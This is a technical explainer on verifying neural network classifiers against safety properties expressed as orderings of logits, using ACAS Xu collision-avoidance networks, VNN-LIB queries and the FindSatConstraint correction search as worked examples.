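# Verifying Neural Network Safety with Ordering Constraints on Logits

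## Background: classifiers, logits and safety properties

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network meets its designers' requirements on every possible input, including untested ones. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or use the positions of two aircraft to choose between "turn left" and "carry on". It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Many safety requirements restrict only the order of these scores. For example, when another aircraft is close and dead ahead, "carry on" must not have the highest score. Such requirements are simpler to handle than most because they don't depend on the scores' exact values.

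### From inputs to logits

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function that takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. The inputs are pixel values, sensor readings or whatever else describes the situation. The outputs are the logits, one per class, written y0, y1 and so on up to y(m−1). The class with the largest logit is the top class, and that is the classifier's prediction. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, work through an example in which the five logits are

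[100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

The top class is class 1, with a logit of 900. The full ranking, from highest logit to lowest, is 1, 4, 2, 3, 0.

The hidden layers sit between the inputs and the logits, and each is made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a fixed number (a weight), sums the results, and adds a constant (a bias). Each hidden neuron then applies a non-linear function to its sum, because otherwise the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula, however many layers it had. The usual choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In matrix form, a hidden layer with weights W and biases b turns the previous layer's values z into ReLU(Wz + b).

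ReLUs let a network compute functions that no linear formula can, such as the absolute value of x. A network can do this with one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that sums them. For x = 3 the output is 3 + 0, and for x = −3 it is 0 + 3. Each ReLU is either active (it outputs its input) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear. This linearity simplifies proofs, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of states.

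A training algorithm sets a network's weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. This is why a network can score well on test data and still break a rule that its designers took for granted.

### ACAS Xu, the standard example

A common example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, solved it offline, and stored the result as a table of scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table covering 120 million discrete situations, with five possible advisories in each. Even after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180, the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily store that much, but certifying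 new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the older avionics needed something under about 120 MB. Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The other two determine which network to run: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values, and the previous advisory, which takes five. There are therefore 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which made these networks a verification benchmark, reports that all 45 together need less than 3 MB.

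The five logits stand for five advisories. Class 0 is "clear of conflict" (no change of course is needed). Classes 1 and 2 are weak left and weak right, turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and classes 3 and 4 are strong left and strong right, turns of 3 degrees per second. The scores in the original networks are costs, so the advisory with the lowest score is selected. Leino and colleagues flip the sign so that the highest logit is selected, as in other classifiers, and this report follows their convention for all ACAS Xu properties from here on.

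In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their final set of networks led to near mid-air collisions slightly less often than the table that the networks approximate (a probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table point by point. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 98% of the points where its advisory is clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of the points where it calls for a turn. Clear-of-conflict situations fill large, uniform regions that are easy to learn, whereas the boundaries between the turning advisories are narrow and intricate, so a good average can hide poor agreement where a turn is due. A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous (a strong left in place of a weak left counts as one), and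 the table itself fails some of the usual safety properties. Still, neither simulation nor average agreement can rule out a bad advisory somewhere in the input space.

### Why a system may need the whole ranking

If the aircraft simply followed the top class, the other four logits would hardly matter. It does not quite work that way. Sensors are noisy, so ACAS Xu works with several possible states of the encounter, each with a weight for how likely it is. The system evaluates the advisories in every one of these states, takes the weighted average of each advisory's scores, and issues the advisory with the best average. An advisory that comes second everywhere can therefore win. Here is a made-up case with three advisories and two equally likely states:

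| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| State B | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The system issues clear of conflict even though it is the top class in neither state. Leino and colleagues take the averaging as a reason to define safety over the order of all the classes. That seems right, but averaging preserves only some ordering properties. A single comparison that holds in every state, such as "weak left scores above clear of conflict", also holds in the average. The looser requirement that *some* turn scores above clear of conflict can fail in the average even when it holds in every state, as the table shows. A proof about the network's output at each state is therefore not necessarily a proof about what the aircraft will do.

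The system also needs the full set of scores for encounters with several intruders, because it scores the advisories for each intruder separately and then combines the scores by summing them or taking the worst case. Boniol and colleagues' compressed version of the table keeps only the winning advisory, so it reproduces the original exactly for one intruder but cannot directly handle more than one.

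Outside aviation, Leino and colleagues give the example of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. Suppose a program classifies several pictures of the same object, averages the logits of the classes that rank near the top, and picks the class with the best average. The chosen class should belong to the same group as at least one of the top classes for the individual pictures. Checking this requirement means reasoning about places further down the ranking.

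Leino and colleagues choose not to go further and constrain the logits' actual values, on the grounds that training does not usually calibrate logits to a meaningful scale and that multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no prediction.

### Rules that forbid without prescribing

Safety properties for networks usually take the form "if the input is like this, the output must be like that", where the "if" part is the precondition and the "must" part is the postcondition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) defines the general problem as deciding, for a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. Any input that meets P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample and refutes the property.

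Katz and colleagues published ten such properties for ACAS Xu. The third has the precondition that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and that both aircraft are flying fast and almost directly at each other. At the speeds given, they would meet in under a second. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" is not the top class.

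The property does not specify which way to turn. Five classes can rank in 120 different orders, and clear of conflict comes first in 24 of them, so the property permits the other 96, including some that put a weak turn first and some that put a strong turn first. Leino and colleagues call such specifications underconstrained and note that many of those written by experts are. This is because an engineer can be certain that "carry on" is wrong in a head-on encounter without being certain which turn is best at every combination of angle and speed. That choice was left to the table, and then to the training. A network can therefore satisfy every safety property and still give poor advice, so its builders have to measure its accuracy separately.

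Some properties do specify which class the network must predict. The most common is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the prediction. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) define it for a desired class i as the requirement that yi exceed every other logit for every input within a given distance of the original. This property also depends only on the order of the logits, and with five classes, 24 of the 120 possible rankings satisfy it.

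### Satisfiability, soundness and completeness

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values to its variables makes it true. For example, "y0 < y1 and y1 < y2" is satisfiable because it is true when y0, y1 and y2 are 1, 2 and 3. Adding "and y2 < y0" makes it unsatisfiable, because the first two constraints imply that y0 < y2.

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. For example, it can find that b = true satisfies "(a or b) and (not a or b)". An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") extends this to formulas about numbers and other objects with their own laws. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli emphasise a design that pairs a SAT solver with one or more theory solvers. Given "y0 < y1 and y1 < y0", the SAT solver treats the two inequalities as unrelated statements and sets both to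 true, and the theory solver for real numbers then rejects the combination.

To prove a property with such a tool, one writes a query that describes a counterexample. If the solver finds the query unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual solver competition works this way. The first version of its query language, VNN-LIB, was a subset of the language that SMT solvers read. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give a minimal query that sets ten inputs to zero and requires y0 ≤ y1. An "unsatisfiable" verdict would prove that y0 > y1 at that input.

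A verification method is sound if it never declares that a property holds when the property is false. Testing a million random inputs and declaring the property proved if none of them fails is unsound, because the next input might fail. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case within its scope. For ReLU networks with linear properties, one complete method is to go through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve the resulting linear problem for each, but this is far too slow to be practical for large networks.

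Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. Suppose a method computes only that y0 lies between 1 and 5 and y1 between 4 and 9. The ranges overlap, so the method has to return "unknown" for the property y0 < y1, even if the property always holds.

Definitions of completeness vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that recognises every true property, while Liu and colleagues also require that a verdict of "violated" is always correct. The two agree on soundness. Both definitions leave open whether the verdict applies to the network in exact arithmetic or to the network as computers run it. Solvers often treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, as Roy and colleagues point out, but computers run it with rounding. Rounding in the solver itself can also undermine soundness. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and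 complete on paper, but their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that the program does not guarantee soundness.

### One input, a whole region, or the weights

An ordering property can serve three quite different tasks. They differ in what is known at the start and what is left to find.

Run-time checking and correction handle one input at a time, after the network has computed its logits. Because the input and logits are known numbers, testing the precondition and comparing a few logits takes almost no computation. If the logits break the rules, correction means finding an ordering that obeys them and rearranging the logits to match. Leino and colleagues do this with a final layer added to the network, and the computation it needs depends on the rules and the number of classes but not on the size of the network. Such a layer cannot show in advance how often,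 or for which inputs, the original network breaks the rules.

Region verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a set, such as all the head-on encounters in the third ACAS Xu property. Because the input can be any point in the set, the logits are functions of the input rather than fixed numbers. A solver has to analyze the network's layers to compare them, so the size of the network matters a great deal. If verification succeeds, we know before the aircraft takes off that the property holds throughout the region. If it fails, it may produce a counterexample, but it does not make the network safer.

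Weight repair looks for new weight values that make the property hold. When Katz and colleagues found an input on which one ACAS Xu network broke a rule, they named retraining as the remedy. Leino and colleagues object that retraining large modern networks takes too many resources to be practical, and that the cycle of retraining and verifying is not guaranteed to end. Editing the weights of a trained network avoids this cycle, but the same weights also determine the output on every other input, so a change that fixes the advisories for head-on encounters can make other advisories wrong.

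## Writing safety properties as orderings of logits

To check an output, prove a property over a region or repair the weights, engineers must first write the property in a form that a program can evaluate. Leino and colleagues propose a deliberately small language for this, whose statements they call safe-ordering constraints. These can restrict how the classes rank in any way, but not how large the logits are.

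### The definition

A safe-ordering constraint is a pair ⟨P, Q⟩. The precondition P is any statement about the input that a program can decide. The postcondition Q consists of ordering literals, which are comparisons of the form yi < yj, joined by "and" and "or". A network f satisfies the constraint at an input x if P is false for x or Q is true for the logits f(x).

The precondition P can involve any computation that finishes with a yes or a no, but Q can only compare logits. For example, P can be "the aircraft are closing at more than 1,500 feet per second", even though calculating the closing speed requires sines and cosines.

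Most systems have several constraints, and only some of their preconditions hold at a given input. The active postcondition at that input joins the corresponding postconditions with "and". Under this definition, the postconditions can contradict each other. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one constraint requires y0 < y1 when x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y1 < y0 when x ≥ 0.5. Both apply at x = 0.5, so no output can satisfy them there.

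A postcondition can express exactly those properties that depend only on the ranking of the logits. A complete ranking of m classes takes m − 1 literals. For example, the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3, 0 is "y0 < y3 and y3 < y2 and y2 < y4 and y4 < y1". Joining rankings with "or" can express any set of them, though the formula is sometimes very long. Conversely, two outputs with the same ranking make exactly the same literals true, so a property is not an ordering property if changing the logits without changing their order can turn a safe output into an unsafe one.

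### Negation and ties

The language has no "not" because swapping the two sides of a literal does the same job: "not y1 < y0" becomes y0 < y1. To negate a longer formula, one swaps every literal and exchanges "and" with "or". For instance, clear of conflict (class 0) is the top class when

y1 < y0 and y2 < y0 and y3 < y0 and y4 < y0,

so it is *not* the top class when

y0 < y1 or y0 < y2 or y0 < y3 or y0 < y4.

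The swap works only if no two logits are equal. When y0 and y1 are both 5, y0 < y1 and y1 < y0 are both false. Leino and colleagues therefore assume that ties never occur. They call this assumption realistic in nearly all practical settings, and suggest nudging the logits apart where it fails. The assumption seems fair for logits with many digits of precision, but less so for coarse ones. An 8-bit logit can take only 256 values, so a network with 1,000 classes must produce ties.

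A tie can make a safe output look unsafe. Suppose that clear of conflict and weak left tie for first place in a head-on encounter. All four literals in the second formula are then false, so the output counts as a violation even if the software resolves the tie in favour of weak left. A correction method that only rearranges the logits may also fail on a tie. If y0 and y1 are both 5, for example, swapping them does not make y0 smaller than y1. Changing the tied values slightly so that they differ fixes both problems, provided that the rest of the system uses the changed values. If the safety check resolves a tie in favour of weak left but the avionics resolve it in favour of clear of conflict, the system still gives the unsafe advisory.

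### The ACAS Xu rules

The rule for head-on encounters is property 3 in the list that Katz and colleagues published. In full, it is:

P: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

Q: y0 < y1 or y0 < y2 or y0 < y3 or y0 < y4

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the angle to it in radians, ψ is its relative heading in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means the aircraft point in opposite directions.

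The choice of network sets part of the precondition, which the formula does not include. Katz and colleagues applied property 3 to 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. The annual solver competition dropped this exemption. As Ladner and colleagues explain, it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, following later work by the original authors. A counterexample on one of the three extra networks therefore violates the competition's version of property 3, but not the version first published.

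Property 2 covers a distant, much slower intruder and requires that clear of conflict not come last:

P: ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60

Q: y1 < y0 or y2 < y0 or y3 < y0 or y4 < y0

It applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. Leino and colleagues use it to show that an output can be accurate and still unsafe. Suppose that P holds, that weak left (class 1) is the correct advisory, and that the logits are

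[100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

The top class is 1, so the prediction is correct, and a test of accuracy alone would count it as a success. But y0 is 100, the smallest of the five, so all four literals are false and the output violates the property. A correct prediction can also satisfy the property, since 18 of the 24 rankings that put weak left first do not put clear of conflict last.

The other properties translate in the same way. The table below lists all ten. "Class 4 is top" is shorthand for four literals joined by "and". The last column gives how many of the 120 possible rankings each property permits.

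| Property | Situation | Postcondition | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | y0 ≥ −1500 (not an ordering) | – |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Class 0 is not last | 96 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | Class 0 is not top | 96 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower | Class 0 is not top | 96 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Class 4 is top | 24 |
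| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Class 0 is top | 24 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither class 3 nor class 4 is top | 72 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Class 0 or class 1 is top | 48 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Class 3 is top | 24 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Class 0 is top | 24 |

Property 7 needs both "and" and "or". One way to write it is "(y3 < y0 and y4 < y0) or (y3 < y1 and y4 < y1) or (y3 < y2 and y4 < y2)", which means that at least one of the three milder advisories must have a higher logit than both strong turns.

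### Robustness and groups of classes

For local robustness around an input a where the network predicts class c, P requires every coordinate of x to be within a distance ε of the same coordinate of a. Q requires yj < yc for every other class j, so it has m − 1 literals joined by "and", or 99 for a classifier with 100 classes. Because c is the network's own prediction, the constraint requires the network to predict c for every x that satisfies P, even if c is the wrong label for a.

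With two classes, a single literal is enough. Leino and colleagues take 500 such constraints from the Collision Detection benchmark, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each constraint covers a small box around one input. If two boxes with opposite predictions overlapped, the active postcondition in the overlap would be "y0 < y1 and y1 < y0". They report that it is simple to check that no input causes this conflict.

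Their rule for the CIFAR-100 pictures is much larger. Each of the 20 groups has five classes, and all five in the predicted class's group must outrank the other 95. For a group C, the constraint is:

P: the top class is in C

Q: yj < yi for every i in C and every j outside C

Q has 5 × 95 = 475 literals, all joined by "and". There are 20 such constraints, one per group, and exactly one is active for any picture. The precondition is a decidable condition on the input even though it depends on the network's prediction, because we can check it by running the network.

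This rule is far stricter than those for ACAS Xu. Of all the rankings whose top class lies in a given group, only one in 3,764,376 has the group's five classes in the top five places. A classifier can easily label an image correctly while breaking the rule, for example by ranking the correct type of tree first and a plant from another group second.

### What orderings cannot express

Unlike the other nine properties, Property 1 bounds a logit's value. Katz and colleagues wrote it for the original networks, where low scores are good, and it requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500. With the sign flipped, this becomes y0 ≥ −1500. Subtracting 2,000 from all five logits keeps their order but can push y0 below the limit, so no combination of ordering literals is equivalent to Property 1.

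A required margin between scores can't be written as an ordering, for the same reason. "Weak left must beat clear of conflict by at least 10" distinguishes the scores 900 and 899 from the scores 900 and 100, which rank the same way. Probability thresholds can't be written as orderings either. Classifiers commonly turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves order, so "left is more probable than right" is an ordering of the logits, but "left is at least 90% probable" also depends on how far apart they are. With two classes, logits of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 73%, while logits of 10 and 0 give it more than 99.99%.

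Other properties compare two runs of a network. Monotonicity, for example, requires an output to rise, or at least not fall, when a particular input rises. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that requires this of networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. An ordering literal instead compares two logits from the same run. Leino and colleagues exclude properties that compare runs by restricting their definition to properties of single runs.

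Logit orderings also cannot capture the safety of a whole flight. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input, and a sequence of individually permissible advisories can still be unsafe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop of advisory and movement and found the system unsafe. Per-input orderings are at best a partial substitute for such an analysis because they don't model how the aircraft move.

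### Do the logits' values matter?

Leino and colleagues have a good case, based on calibration and rescaling, for ignoring the logits' values in an image classifier. Using only orderings also makes outputs easier to correct. Correcting an output to meet an arbitrary specification could require solving an arbitrarily complex problem while the system waits. With orderings, permuting the logits that the network has already computed is always enough, as long as some ordering satisfies the active postcondition.

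Both applications that the paper uses to motivate orderings average the logits, which is a problem because averages depend on the logits' values, not just their order. Suppose an ACAS Xu encounter has two equally likely states. In the first, clear of conflict scores 3 and weak left scores 1. In the second, they score 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so clear of conflict has the higher average. If the scores in the second state are multiplied by ten, the order within each state is unchanged, but the averages become 6.5 and 10.5, so weak left has the higher average.

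The rescaling argument holds only when the outputs are multiplied by the same factor in every state, which would have changed nothing. An ordering constraint also permits a different factor for every input. The calibration argument is also weak for ACAS Xu, because its networks learned to reproduce a table of scores that had a scale, and the engineers' threshold of 1,500 in property 1 makes sense only on that scale.

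The CIFAR-100 rule works better. Leino and colleagues imagine a program that averages values only for classes that reach the top five for at least one picture. If every picture obeys the rule, each of these classes belongs to the same group as some picture's top class, so the winner does too, whatever the averages are. Orderings are enough when, as here, they rule out every harmful use of the values; otherwise, an engineer needs a more expressive specification language.

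Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties are orderings. The exception, property 1, accounts for 45 of the benchmark's 186 problems because the competition checks it on all 45 networks.

### The solvers' language: VNN-LIB

Region solvers generally read properties in VNN-LIB, whose queries describe counterexamples. To turn a safe-ordering constraint into a query, one keeps P and negates Q. For property 3, the negated postcondition in version 2.0 is

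`(assert (and (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[0] Y[2]) (>= Y[0] Y[3]) (>= Y[0] Y[4])))`

with the operator written before its arguments. (The competition's own files use the original scores, so their comparisons point the other way.) Local robustness goes in the opposite direction: its m − 1 literals joined by "and" become m − 1 comparisons joined by "or", because a single rival class that draws level is enough for a counterexample.

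The query uses ≥ rather than >, so a tie counts as a counterexample. With strict comparisons, a verdict of "unsatisfiable" would prove only that "clear of conflict" never wins outright, and it could still tie. VNN-LIB also has no "not", so whoever writes the query must choose between strict and non-strict comparisons. Rounding still makes near-ties hard to judge. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues reran every reported counterexample. If a counterexample's output met the query only to within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used to refute another tool's proof.

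VNN-LIB can express more constraints on outputs than safe ordering can. It allows comparisons with constants, which are needed for property 1, and version 2.0 allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, which can express margins. The sources disagree about how much of this arithmetic is new. Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things version 1.0 could not express. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it, so each description may be true of some tools.

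VNN-LIB is the narrower language on the input side. It has no sine or cosine, so the closing-speed precondition can't be translated directly. The designers of a power-grid benchmark had the same problem and moved the trigonometry into the network. Another team needed an output limit that varied with the input, so it added connections that copied the inputs to the outputs. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input array and one output array, so comparing two runs meant merging two copies into one network. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that will be deployed, and that merging prevents a solver from reusing results from one copy when it analyzes the other.

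Version 2.0 removes several of these limits. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and the competition first used it in 2026. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside the hidden layers. Marking two declarations as "equal-to" indicates to the solver that they are the same network. A query can then express a violation of monotonicity directly: the second input is larger than the first in one coordinate and equal in the rest, yet the second output is smaller. A similar marker, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

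The new version also has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, which Roy and colleagues wrote out in the proof assistant Agda to check its consistency. Each query must state its number type, which can be a floating-point format or "real". The type "real" explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding in the network, so the result may be unsound.

All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the secondary track came only in version 2.0. One of these covers the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, with 50 problems across 31 networks. Researchers have studied these networks since 2017, but no safe-ordering constraint can express their monotonicity properties.

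## Finding a conjunction that guarantees the property at one input

Checking a classifier's logits against the rules is easy, but correcting them is harder because a postcondition containing "or" can be satisfied in more than one way. For example, the ACAS Xu rule for head-on encounters requires at least one of the four turns to outrank "clear of conflict". Leino and colleagues choose how to satisfy the rules before correcting the logits, by searching for a conjunction of ordering literals that guarantees every rule in force at the input and that at least one set of logits can satisfy.

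### The steps of the search

Leino and colleagues call the search FindSatConstraint. It takes the constraints, the input x and the logits y, and works as follows:

1. Evaluate every precondition at x, and keep the postconditions whose preconditions hold.
2. Join these with "and" to form the active postcondition.
3. Expand the active postcondition into disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a conjunction of literals.
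4. Move to the front of the list the alternatives that don't require any class to outrank the current top class.
5. Go down the list and return the first alternative that is satisfiable. If there isn't one, report that no solution exists.

Step 3 works like multiplying out brackets in algebra. It turns "(a or b) and (c or d)" into "(a and c) or (a and d) or (b and c) or (b and d)". Each alternative is one way of meeting all the active rules. The number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the number of rules; ten rules with two options each give 1,024.

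Steps 4 and 5 use the order graph of each alternative, which has a node for every class and an edge from i to j for every literal yj < yi. Edges therefore point from the higher class to the lower one. A root is a node with no incoming edge, so no literal puts another class above it. Step 4 looks for alternatives in which the current top class is a root, and step 5 looks for graphs without cycles.

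### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with four classes outputs y = [7, 9, 2, 4]. The top class is 1, and the full ranking is 1, 0, 3, 2. Two postconditions are active:

Q1: y0 < y1 or y0 < y2

Q2: y1 < y0 or y3 < y2

The output satisfies Q1 because 7 is less than 9. It violates Q2, because 9 is not less than 7 and 4 is not less than 2. Expanding "Q1 and Q2" gives four alternatives:

| Alternative | Edges | Is class 1 a root? | Is there a cycle? |
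|---|---|---|---|
| y0 < y1 and y1 < y0 | 1→0, 0→1 | No | Yes |
| y0 < y1 and y3 < y2 | 1→0, 2→3 | Yes | No |
| y0 < y2 and y1 < y0 | 2→0, 0→1 | No | No |
| y0 < y2 and y3 < y2 | 2→0, 2→3 | Yes | No |

The alternative "y0 < y1 and y1 < y0" contradicts itself. "y0 < y2 and y1 < y0" is possible, but it puts class 0 above class 1, so class 1 would no longer rank first. The other two alternatives let class 1 still rank first, and the search moves them to the front of the list. It then tests "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2", finds no cycle, and returns that conjunction without testing the rest.

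### Why the cycle test works

A conjunction of ordering literals is satisfiable exactly when its order graph has no cycle. For example, the edges of the cycle i → j → k → i stand for yj < yi, yk < yj and yi < yk. Together they give yi < yk < yj < yi, which is impossible because yi can't be smaller than itself. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

Now suppose that the graph has no cycle. Then it has a root, because otherwise one could walk backwards along the edges forever, and with finitely many nodes, the walk would eventually revisit a node, which would make a cycle. We can append the root to a list, delete it and its edges from the graph, and repeat with what remains, which also has no cycle. The finished list is a topological order, meaning that every edge runs from an earlier class to a later one. We then assign the values m, m − 1, ..., 1 to the classes in that order.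 This makes every literal yj < yi true, because class i comes before class j and so has the larger value.

For "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2", one topological order is 1, 2, 0, 3. It gives y1 = 4, y2 = 3, y0 = 2 and y3 = 1, which satisfy both literals. These values only prove that a solution exists; the correction rearranges the network's own logits.

The proof relies on logits having enough distinct possible values. Real-valued logits always do, but an 8-bit logit has only 256, so no 8-bit output can satisfy a conjunction that puts 257 classes in a single chain.

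SMT solvers use a more general form of this test for difference logic, whose formulas limit the difference between two variables. UPC's *General overview of a T-Solver for Difference Logic*, a set of slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, gives the example

a − b ≤ 2, b − c ≤ 3, c − a ≤ −7.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to −2, so the three inequalities together would require 0 ≤ −2. In general, if each inequality becomes an edge with its number as a weight, the set is inconsistent exactly when some cycle has a negative total. *Predicate Abstraction via Symbolic Decision Procedures* includes the extra condition needed for strict comparisons, which is that a cycle with a total of zero is also a contradiction if at least one of its comparisons is strict. Ordering literals are all strict and have weight zero, so every cycle is a contradiction.

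The general test could also handle required margins, such as y0 − y1 ≤ −10. The search would need little change, but the correction would need a new method, because rearranging the logits does not always produce a large enough gap.

### The test as matrix arithmetic

Leino and colleagues run the cycle test with matrices, which suit graphics processors. The simplest such test starts from an m × m matrix A that has a 1 in row i and column j if the graph has an edge from i to j, and a 0 otherwise. The entry of Aᵏ in row i and column j is non-zero exactly when one can get from i to j in k steps.

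A walk of m steps passes through m + 1 nodes, counting repeats. The graph has only m nodes, so the walk must visit some node twice, which requires a cycle. Conversely, if the graph has a cycle, a walk can follow it for any number of steps. The graph is therefore acyclic exactly when A^m contains only zeros. Any higher power works equally well, so A^m can be replaced by a power that repeated squaring reaches quickly. For 100 classes, seven squarings give A^128.

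In the worked example, no power of the matrix A for "y0 < y1 and y1 < y0" is zero, because the edges between classes 0 and 1 form a cycle. For "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2", A² is zero because neither edge ends where the other begins.

A variant of this computation records the length of the longest path between each pair of classes. Sorting the classes by the length of the longest path leading to each one gives a topological order, so the cycle check also helps with the later reordering.

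### Keeping the current prediction

An output can break a rule even when its top class is correct, so a correction should keep the top class if possible. In an acyclic order graph, the classes that can come first are exactly the roots, because any root can start a topological order, while a class with an incoming edge must rank below some other class. Class c is a root if column c of the matrix A contains only zeros.

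Putting these alternatives first ensures that the search never rules out the current top class unnecessarily. To prove this, let c be the current top class, and suppose that some safe output z also has c on top. Because z is safe, it satisfies at least one alternative. The graph of that alternative has no cycle, since z satisfies it, and c is a root, since no class outranks c in z. The front of the list therefore contains at least one satisfiable alternative, and the search stops before it reaches any alternative that would prevent c from being on top. The full transparency guarantee also requires the reordering to put c first.

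The search needs both tests because a root is useless if its graph has a cycle. Suppose the same two rules are active but class 3 is on top. Class 3 is a root in the graph of "y0 < y1 and y1 < y0" because neither literal mentions it, so this contradictory alternative moves to the front, along with "y0 < y2 and y1 < y0". The cycle test rejects the contradiction, and the search returns "y0 < y2 and y1 < y0". If class 0 is on top instead, no alternative can keep it there, because Q1 requires another class to outrank it. The search then returns "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2", the first satisfiable alternative in the list.

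For a given set of active rules, the top class is the only feature of the logits that affects the answer. With only a few rules, engineers could therefore run the search in advance for every combination of active rules and top class, and store the results in a table. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of rules grows, because r rules can have up to 2^r active combinations.

### Soundness and completeness

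Expanding a formula into DNF does not change which outputs satisfy it, so an output satisfies the active postcondition if and only if it satisfies at least one of the alternatives. The guarantees for FindSatConstraint follow from this and the cycle test.

The search is sound. If it returns a conjunction q, then every output z that satisfies q also satisfies every constraint at x. Since q is one of the alternatives, z satisfies the active postcondition, and therefore every postcondition whose precondition holds at x. The remaining constraints hold because their preconditions are false. At least one such z exists because the order graph of q has no cycle.

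The search is complete. It reports that there is no solution only after finding a cycle in every alternative. No output can satisfy an alternative that contains a cycle, so in that case no output satisfies the active postcondition. The list of alternatives is finite, so the search always ends with either a conjunction or this report.

If no rule is active, the DNF is a single alternative with no literals. Its graph has no edges and therefore no cycles, so the search returns the empty conjunction, which every output satisfies.

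When the search finds no solution, the problem is in the rules, and retraining the network cannot help. The two constraints that conflict at x = 0.5 were invented, but contradictions also occur in practice. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) tested a correction layer on a network that identifies a blood cell's type from its gene activity. If certain marker genes are active enough, the rules require at least one of the associated cell types to get a sufficiently high probability. Some cells triggered rules that no prediction could satisfy together. The layer left the network's output unchanged for these cells, and Pal and Li excluded these cells when they measured how often the predictions obeyed the rules.

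The soundness proof treats each precondition as a fixed fact about x, which can cause two problems. First, the input data may be wrong. If a sensor misreads the distance to an intruder, for example, the head-on rule may not become active in a real head-on encounter, and the search will leave it out. Second, some preconditions depend on the network's own prediction. If the correction changes the top class, a rule about the new prediction might apply even though the search did not include it. The CIFAR-100 rules avoid this second problem because any output that satisfies them has its top class in the originally predicted group.

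### What committing to one alternative gives up

The returned conjunction guarantees the property, but it usually also rules out some safe outputs. In the worked example, 10 of the 24 possible rankings satisfy both Q1 and Q2, but only 6 of those 10 satisfy "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2". The other four rank class 2 above class 0 and class 0 above class 1, so class 1 is not ranked first in any of them.

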